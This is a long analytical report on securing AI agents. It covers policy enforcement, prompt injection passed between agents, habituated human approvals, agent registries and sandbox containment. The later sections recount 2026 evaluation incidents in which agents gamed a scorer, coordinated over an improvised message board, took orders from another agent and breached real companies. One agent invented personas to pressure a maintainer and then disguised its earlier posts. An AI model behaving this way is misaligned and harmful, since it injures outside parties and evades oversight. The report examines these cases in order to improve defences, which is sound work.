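The rule is that, on every route through the plan, the agent makes no payment until someone has confirmed the account. If any route breaks the rule, the software shows that route to the privileged model, which can rewrite the plan. Because the map of routes includes some that could never occur, the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

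This works only for agents that write a plan in advance, but most agents decide each step as they go. It also can't detect a harmful project that someone has spread over several tasks. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could break a harmful goal into steps that each meet the requirements, and suggests that people review unusual patterns. For harms that can be counted, such as money spent or records read, a running total across tasks is more dependable.

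The rules themselves may be wrong, and McCann concedes that enforcement doesn't correct them. Joshi and colleagues describe how policies go wrong gradually in financial firms. A firm introduces an agent to support its staff's decisions, then relaxes the confirmation requirements step by step. Eventually the agent has high-risk powers that nobody decided to give it, and it is still governed by rules written for a cautious pilot.

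Written rules are at least easier to inspect and correct than a model's weights. A company can read them, test them on last year's payments, and set permissions to expire unless somebody renews them. Somebody then has to decide whether to keep each permission, which nobody did in the financial firms. But people have to write and maintain these rules, and Debenedetti and colleagues list that work among CaMeL's main limitations.

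### Instructions passed between agents

Authority is harder to track when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent took the user's requests, a second searched a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

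The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. As a result, the third agent's plan included a second step, an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy is vulnerable if even one tool returns untrusted data.

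The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. The other carries data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planner. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Protecting the agents individually accounted for most of the gain, but every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. In the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the task success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

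Multi-CaMeL requires every agent in the chain to run compatible software, which a company can insist on for its own agents but not for a supplier's. Delegated credentials protect less, but they work regardless of what software the other agent runs. If an agent can pass on only part of its own authority, for a shorter time, then an agent at the end of the chain can't spend more than the first one could, though it may still spend that amount on the wrong thing.

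### Approvals given by habit

Many of these systems send difficult cases to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than individual commands.

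An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so developers doing ordinary work may refuse more often. But that doesn't explain as easily why the refusal rate fell within sessions.

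Other studies suggest similar problems with user approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they asked for changes half as often, though better code could explain some of that.

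For the invoice company, approval reduces the chance that a hostile email succeeds. If the owner caught forged payments as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, an expected loss of $20,000 a year would fall only to about $17,300. A company that relies on approval to make up for a loose spending limit may therefore get very little protection from interrupting the owner.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Running commands in a sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* let users grant a permission with defined limits and reuse it, so 41.9% of tool calls went ahead without a new prompt. Labels on data can also reduce prompts, because a person needs to see only the actions that the policy can't clear.

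Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think that studies of defences like CaMeL miss this benefit. Such studies compare a protected agent that works alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person's approval for every risky action. They built an agent that takes the policy into account when it plans, which reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The agent can also ask a person to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the owner checks the email once and the agent does all ten without asking permission for each. The owner then has only one decision to make carefully, but a mistake in it affects all ten jobs.

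The other remedy is to have a model do the reviewing. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. It did worse in an earlier test, letting through 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

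A model that reviews another model's actions is outside the agent, but its answers aren't fixed like those of a policy engine. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared commercial agents with the research on permissions. It found that the agents mostly rely on asking the user for approval or on a model reviewer, and largely lack the firm enforcement that researchers recommend. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems, which they may do better if the agent hasn't already asked them to approve many harmless commands.

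## What can a registry of agents do?

A permission check can block a bad payment, but if one goes through, the bank needs to know which agent sent it, who deployed that agent and who can switch it off. A registry is a maintained record of these facts, though the records people call registries vary considerably in what they contain and who can read them.

### Inventories, directories and public registers

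A company inventory lists the agents that the company itself runs. In a design published by ABT Labs, each entry has a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, a risk tier, a list of permitted systems and a status such as active or suspended. An agent without an entry gets no credentials, so it can't log in to any system.

A directory helps agents from different organisations find and check each other. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, an agent's operator publishes a file with the agent's name, its web address, the tasks it offers and the login methods it accepts. A supplier's agent could read this file before sending an invoice to the company's agent.

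A public register is kept by an authority, and the law decides who must file an entry.

| Registry | What an entry holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Company inventory | Owner, permissions, risk tier, status | The company and its auditors |
| Directory | Address, services offered, means of verification | Any agent or service that might deal with the agent |
| Public register | Responsible company, purpose, legal status | The public, with some parts reserved for officials |

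None of these is enough for the bank. It can't read the company's inventory, and a directory entry may not lead to a legal person. An entry in a public register names a company but usually covers a whole product, which may be running as thousands of separate agents.

### Identifiers and agent cards

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has led three papers on closing this gap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to an agent's more consequential outputs, such as purchases. The identifier can link to an agent card, which records how the underlying system did in tests and what incidents it has had; what tools and goals this particular agent has; and which people and companies are involved in developing and running it. The card can include more detail when the agent's work is riskier.

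Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, argue that the identifier should refer to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with its own history. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies one plane, but an inspector can also use it to look up facts about every plane of that model. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with one part shared by all instances of a system and another unique to the instance. They would start with a short record containing the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and links to any agents that created this one or that it created.

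They recommend only limited trials, in settings where an agent can do a lot of damage, such as large payments or contact with real people. They think agents without an ID should still be able to use services, though a service might limit how many requests such an agent can make.

In their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues add identity binding, which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates, which let the authorities find a car's owner without showing the owner's name to everyone on the road. A shop could likewise use an agent's ID to confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent, while an intermediary keeps the person's name and releases it only when there is a legal reason.

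### What makes an identifier worth checking

Anyone can copy an identifier, so it has to be bound to a credential that is hard to copy, usually a digital signature. The agent's software uses a secret key to compute a signature for each request. The bank can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. *IDs for AI Systems* lists three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing an ID and attributing it to a trusted company, and attaching someone else's genuine ID to a different agent. A signature that covers both the payment details and the ID helps against all three.

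Many agents have weaker credentials than this. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to prove later who did what. Fixed access keys are little better, because anyone who obtains one can use it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to whoever operates it.

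The bank must also check the identifier before it sends the money, and someone must be able to revoke the identifier. How quickly revocation stops an agent depends on how often its status is checked. Suppose a hijacked agent makes one payment a minute and the bank downloads the list of suspended agents once an hour. The agent could make up to 60 payments after its suspension. If its credential instead expired every five minutes and the issuer refused to renew it, the agent could make about five.

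A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the signed record is accurate. Chan and colleagues note that as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published for the first version. An ID that linked to that card would have passed every check but described an older system.

### One bad payment, traced with and without a registry

Suppose the invoice company has hired an accounting firm, which runs agents for forty clients. One of these agents fails to detect a forged email and starts a subagent to handle the bill, and the subagent pays the forger $1,900. The real supplier complains two weeks later.

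Without a registry, the bank's records show only that someone used the owner's login. The owner, the bookkeeper and several agents all share it, and the owner denies making the payment. The bank can block the login, but that also stops the company from paying wages. At the company's request, the accounting firm's staff search the logs of every agent that worked for the company that day. Until they find the agent that made the payment, the firm doesn't know what went wrong, and the same email may be fooling agents that work for its other clients.

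Now suppose the bank requires a signed identifier for any payment by an agent. The payment record includes the subagent's identifier, and its registry entry names the accounting firm, a contact there and the subagent's parent agent. The bank suspends both agents without interrupting anyone else. The firm knows which log to check, finds the email there and searches for it in its other clients' mailboxes. The registry supplied only the names and links, and the firm still needed a log, which is why *Visibility into AI Agents* treats activity logs as a separate measure.

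The email came from a throwaway address, so the registry doesn't identify the forger. The best remaining lead is the account that received the money, because banks already have to verify their customers' identities. In this case, the registry helps stop the losses and settle who should bear them, but catching the thief depends on those older banking rules.

*IDs for AI Systems* describes a more favourable case, in which a user's agent creates subagents, perhaps through several companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might already be able to do this by tracing internet addresses, so in this example IDs might only save time. A scammer could also choose a company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone service refuses calls without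 them.

### NIST's identity project

Signatures and identifiers are useful between organisations only if both use the same standards. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is responsible for this work. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with basic questions for industry, such as how a company might identify its agents.

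The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk given on November 10. A project to demonstrate the technology was still only planned at that point. NIST has released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and in October it published a second article, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. A week after the talk, the project's web page still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments", and a draft project description had yet to appear. (The page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".)

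The project also leaves out the hardest part of the bank's problem. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the project isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may be. A company can issue credentials to agents it runs itself, and NIST thinks existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 already cover much of that work. By contrast, a shop that receives an order from a stranger's personal agent has little control over how that agent identifies itself. Work on credentials for consumer agents is still at an early stage, so standards are least developed for the kind of agent that has recently spread fastest, which includes Muse and Dots.

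Other official work in 2026 has also been mostly advice. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on adopting agents. Radiant Logic's *Five Eyes on Agentic AI* reads it as an endorsement of a registry of agent identities, though Radiant Logic sells identity software and has an interest in that reading. Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents (PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026)). New York has opened a registration scheme, but for large developers rather than agents.

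### Public registers in Europe and China

The two best-known public registers of AI were designed before personal agents became common. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets up a database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, a provider must enter its own name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of the data and logic it uses, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities that use these systems must register too. A provider that thinks its system is exempt, despite being meant for a use the Act lists, must still register it and summarise why.

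That last duty is valuable because it lets outsiders see and challenge a company's own judgement. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping it and postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The database therefore offers little evidence so far about what such a register achieves.

An agent that screens job applicants would need an entry under the Act. The invoice agent wouldn't, because paying bills isn't among the listed uses. A provider that sells a hiring agent to a thousand private companies files one entry for the product, so a rejected applicant could look up who made the agent but not which companies use it.

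China has more experience with registries. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the authorities within ten working days of launching a service. The filing includes the company's own assessment of the algorithm's risks. The company must display its filing number in its app or on its website, with a link to a shorter public version of the filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the first 30 entries in August 2022, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

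Later rules extended filing to generative AI services offered to the public, and by the end of 2024 the administration had counted 302 filed services. China has shown that a government can get large companies to file, and its regulator knows who runs each service and what risks the company admitted to. But the number of filings doesn't show whether they prevented any harm. The entries cover services rather than individual agents, so they would be no more help than the EU's in finding which user's agent made a payment.

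### What developers disclose without being made to

Where no law requires companies to register their agents, outsiders have to piece together a register from whatever the companies choose to publish. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* for 30 widely used agents, looking for 45 facts about each. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 facts. Most of the gaps concerned safety and how the agents deal with websites and other third parties.

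Of the 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information. The missing share was 66% for business workflow agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Developers published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

The findings on identification matter more for a registry. Staufer and colleagues found 21 agents with no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven had published stable identifying details that a website could use to recognise them, and six were explicitly set up to look like people using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a website could verify their origin. That signature identifies the product but not the customer using it, so a shop with a complaint would still have to go through OpenAI.

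Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, so some may identify themselves in ways their developers haven't written down. The index also covers agents available by the end of 2025, so it predates Muse and Dots. But the developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Voluntary disclosure seems unlikely to produce a register that a bank could use.

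Some developers also have commercial reasons not to identify their agents. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent didn't identify itself as an agent when visiting Amazon's site. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching something for its user works just like a human assistant, so websites' rules for automated visitors shouldn't apply. Websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself, so even honest developers have a reason not to identify theirs.

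### Who enforces the register, and who stays off it

*Visibility into AI Agents* concedes that information about agents is not enough by itself, because the people they harm may have no power to act on it. A register can still restrict agents if the businesses they rely on consult it. Agents need banks, telephone companies and online shops to get much done, and each of these can refuse an agent without a valid entry. Governments could require such checks for the most consequential services. A bank that checks the register before every large payment is using it as an authority limit, so the register helps to block payments as well as trace them.

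The people who vouch for entries need checking too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often did none of the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified. An agent registry that accepted entries without checking them could attract untrustworthy agents for the same reason.

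A more common objection is that criminals won't register. That is probably true, but a register can still narrow the search. Suppose there are 100,000 agents, of which 100 are malicious. If 95% of the honest agents register and none of the malicious ones do, the unregistered group contains 4,995 honest agents and 100 malicious ones. About 1 in 51 is malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall, so a bank could sensibly take extra care with that group. If only half of the honest agents register, the figure falls to about 1 in 500, and the bank learns very little from the fact that an agent is unregistered.

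So the register's usefulness against criminals depends on how many honest people join. Even in the better case, 98% of unregistered agents are harmless, and refusing them all would mostly shut out people who run their own agents or haven't registered yet. This supports Chan and colleagues' proposal to limit unregistered agents rather than ban them, at least for small transactions. A bank might reasonably refuse an unregistered agent that requests a large transfer.

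Criminals can also use someone else's ID, either by stealing it or by borrowing it from a willing owner. Chan and colleagues think the risk of lasting damage to the owner's reputation will discourage lending. Theft is more worrying because the ID then points to an innocent person, who may not know how to prove that the system is wrong. The researchers recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. An agent can also avoid the check by using a service's ordinary website and passing for a human, as some already do. Agents that stay off the register entirely are a separate problem.

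### Keeping up with copies

Software can register subagents automatically, which matters because an agent can create ten in a few seconds, too fast for a clerk to review an entry for each. The accounting firm could register its invoice agent once, with a responsible person and a set of permissions. Its software could then issue each new instance an identifier with a link to its parent.

Websites need certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, made these certificates free and automatic. People who run their own agents might have to go through a large company to get an ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for them.

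*IDs for AI Systems* also explains when a copy needs a new identifier. If a user reopens a saved session, the agent should keep its old identifier, because its past incidents are still relevant. If a user splits a session into two branches, each branch should get its own identifier, linked to the original. A retrained version should count as a new system.

This works as long as the company running the agents can see the copying. A user can break the link by pasting an old session's contents into a new one. Someone could also combine agents from two companies into a third, and neither company would know. To detect these cases reliably, companies would have to compare what their users type in different sessions. Chan and colleagues think this may be justified only for high-stakes uses.

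### What a register reveals about its users

The most serious drawback is the loss of privacy. If people use agents for shopping, banking and medical appointments, a record of what those agents do would reveal much of their lives. Websites could track an agent's identifier from one service to another, as they already track people with cookies. A government could force the registry to reveal who was behind an agent that contacted a journalist. Chan and colleagues raise most of these dangers themselves, and add that companies might use the records to rank customers and turn some away unfairly.

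A registry can also help attackers. If a leak shows that an agent handles large payments and visits the same supplier's website every morning, an attacker knows which agent to target and where to plant a prompt injection.

The main reply to privacy objections is that a registry can limit what it reveals. A bank can learn that a verified company is responsible for an agent without learning what else the agent does. An agent could show different identifiers to different services, so that only the issuer could connect them, although this would make it harder to notice an agent that misbehaves on several services. Registries can delete old records, and rules could require officials to get an outside adjudicator's approval before they see a name. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that anyone consulting the records should get only as much detail as a legitimate purpose requires. Sometimes aggregate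 figures would be enough, though a regulator overseeing high-risk activity might need records that identify users.

These measures reduce the harm from routine snooping, but somebody still has to hold a list that connects identifiers to names, which is worth stealing. The simplest protection is to keep most agents off the list. There is a strong case for registering an agent that can move $50,000, but little need to register one that compares train times. The EU's database shows that deciding who may read the entries is a political question as well as a technical one. The public can read the entries for software that screens job applicants, but those for police, migration and border-control systems are in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

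## Can containment hold a capable agent?

An unregistered agent still runs on somebody's computer, and whoever controls that computer can limit what the agent can reach. Authority limits determine which of an agent's requests go through, while containment puts as much as possible out of its reach in the first place. If the invoice agent's computer has no connection to the payroll files, the company doesn't need a rule to keep the agent from opening them.

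The sandbox is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The model's weights normally stay on other servers, and the sandbox carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a program. So when people say that an agent escaped, they usually mean that its actions reached systems outside the sandbox, not that the model copied itself somewhere else.

Network isolation limits which other computers the sandbox can contact. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks every connection that isn't on a short list. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to allow only a connection to the model by default, and to verify this before each test.

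Live monitoring deals with whatever the barriers let through. A second program, often another model, checks the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. It can block a suspicious action before it happens, or alert a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of these techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Someone also needs the means and the authority to stop a run. Cutting the connection between the model and the sandbox ends the agent's work at once, but it doesn't undo anything the agent has already sent elsewhere.

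### The proof that perfect containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no containment method can work for every possible program. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm could examine any other program and its input and always answer correctly whether running it would hurt people.
2. Take any harmless calculation, T, and write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
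3. The new program is harmful only if T finishes, so Harm's answer would reveal whether T finishes.
4. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every T. Harm therefore can't exist.

A system that let every harmless program run and stopped every harmful one would need to contain something like Harm, so it can't exist either. McCann uses Rice's theorem to make a closely related argument about filters.

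The usual reply is that an owner only has to contain one particular agent, not every possible program. The owner can stop anything that looks doubtful and accept that this will sometimes stop harmless work. The owner also doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. If the program in step 2 gets one hour before the computer shuts down, it doesn't matter whether T would ever have finished. If the computer has no network connection, the program can't email the payroll file, whatever its code contains.

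However, an agent that can reach nothing can do very little, and denying it resources works only if the operator has actually done so. Three disclosures in summer 2026 concerned cases in which the operator either wrongly believed it had cut off access or had chosen to allow some.

Between July 21 and August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. All three had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' agents run with, because filters against hacking would have blocked the behaviour the tests were meant to measure. The tests therefore relied on containment for protection that several layers provide together in ordinary use.

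### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, and they weren't supposed to be able to communicate. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared package service on its own network, and that service could reach the internet. Containment failed at this service, which had flaws that nobody knew about. The agents used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other.

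Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

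The agents' attack on Hugging Face began with tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found a way to produce any flag without solving the task. OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, but the agents expected it to, and hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool it. The attack grew out of this work, mainly as an attempt to learn how the scorer operated, and it did not improve the agents' scores.

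The agents divided up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others passed its assignments on, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

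Isolating agents from each other matters as much as isolating them from the internet. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. We would expect about two to find one. The other 19,998 stay inside if the agents can't communicate, but if those two describe the way out on a shared message board, every agent that reads it can follow.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents left the message board after writing that the attack was unethical. One agent noted in its reasoning that its user had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

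The agents ran without OpenAI's filters against hacking, the standing instructions it gives its products, or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for written reasoning on these tests either. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the package service offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next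 day.

Hugging Face discovered the attack independently. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to the blogger Dubach, and announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents, and on July 20 it connected them to the breach. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

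The victim's defences were the main limit on the harm, though luck may have helped. Activity fell sharply on July 12 because many of the runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Four of those runs had the same target, so the six count as three incidents. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet.

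The three incidents involved different models, and each model responded differently to signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs its reasoning recognised that the company's systems were real, and in all four it continued. It obtained several hundred rows of data from a live database.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Its early reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. The package ran on 15 real systems, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
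- An internal research model, the newest of the three, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped without any prompting.

The filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products were off, but the models had been through their usual safety training. Nobody noticed the attacks at the time. Anthropic began its search on July 23 and found all three incidents the next day. The two victims it reached had not detected anything. PyPI's security systems had removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. Very little else seems to have limited the damage, apart from the research model stopping on its own.

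The fourth case, which Anthropic's first search missed, dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The case was no more severe than the others, according to a preliminary assessment. But it suggests that an agent with an impossible task needs some way to report the problem and stop. OpenAI also identified the lack of one in its own tests.

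Anthropic has since restarted the research model from different points in the record to see what else it might have done. In most reruns it kept attacking, so its original decision to stop, which at first seemed the most encouraging part of the story, may have been luck. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

### AISI's open internet

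AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the institute wanted to measure what the models could do under the same conditions. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. Later agents found those messages and reused the accounts it had left behind.

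AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because there was no dedicated monitoring of the tests.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. This is a real success for that part of containment, though an agent with open internet access had less reason to try. Outside the sandbox, people limited the harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being careful.

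The institute then searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing had resumed by October, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter control of internet access.

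### Was it the model or the setting?

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. There was a good case for this, since somebody had left a connection open, the instructions said it was closed, and the task was to break into a computer. A person who had been told the connection was closed might also have taken too long to realize it was open.

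Anthropic's later assessment largely withdrew that judgement. The company now thinks that its models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and it regrets relying on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The best evidence for this bias comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had been honestly mistaken about its environment, clearer evidence should have made the mistake less likely.

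Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Its main fault seems to have been that it never checked whether the attack was authorised, which clearer instructions might well have fixed.

OpenAI blamed both misalignment and missing safeguards from the start. Under misalignment, it lists reward hacking, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. The missing safeguards were protections it hadn't applied to its own tests. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Using the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

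This is probably the most striking figure in the dispute, because the weights were the same in both conditions, but it calls for some caution. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary in one passage and hasn't published the baseline rate. It also names ChatGPT's harness in one place and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. Wijk and colleagues did not check the figure because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation.

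Even if the figure is exactly right, a reduction of that size is not containment, because about ten of every 1,000 agents that would otherwise have attacked something still would, and the July message board grew from a single agent's first post. The production harness also relies partly on standing instructions, which work only if the model follows them. Anthropic found a similar but smaller effect in its Siren tests when the instructions described the sandbox accurately.

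Anthropic now advises testers to word those instructions as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the connection open, the first still applies, but the second is a false claim about the environment, which gives the model a reason to doubt everything else it sees.

In AISI's incident, by contrast, different models ran in much the same setting. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The numbers are small, and the runs weren't independent, because some agents built on what others had left online. Anthropic found a similar difference in a simulated test that agents could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos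 5.1.

Changing either the setting or the model alone can change the rate a great deal. I don't think the figures show which matters more, since they come from different tests and nobody has varied both in the same experiment. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been sealed. That is very likely true, but a model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real company would also very likely have done much less harm.

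The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* offers a third reading, which locates the problem in the supply chain for tests, since one partner built all four of the tests that went wrong at Anthropic. On this view, models aren't generally escaping, and the places where companies deliberately remove the safeguards are less controlled than anyone had assumed. This fits Anthropic's cases well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI ran the tests on its own infrastructure and had tested the sandbox beforehand. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

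A customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and an agent that processes invoices isn't asked to hack into anything. But a developer has to test a new model's abilities with the filters off, when it knows least about the model.

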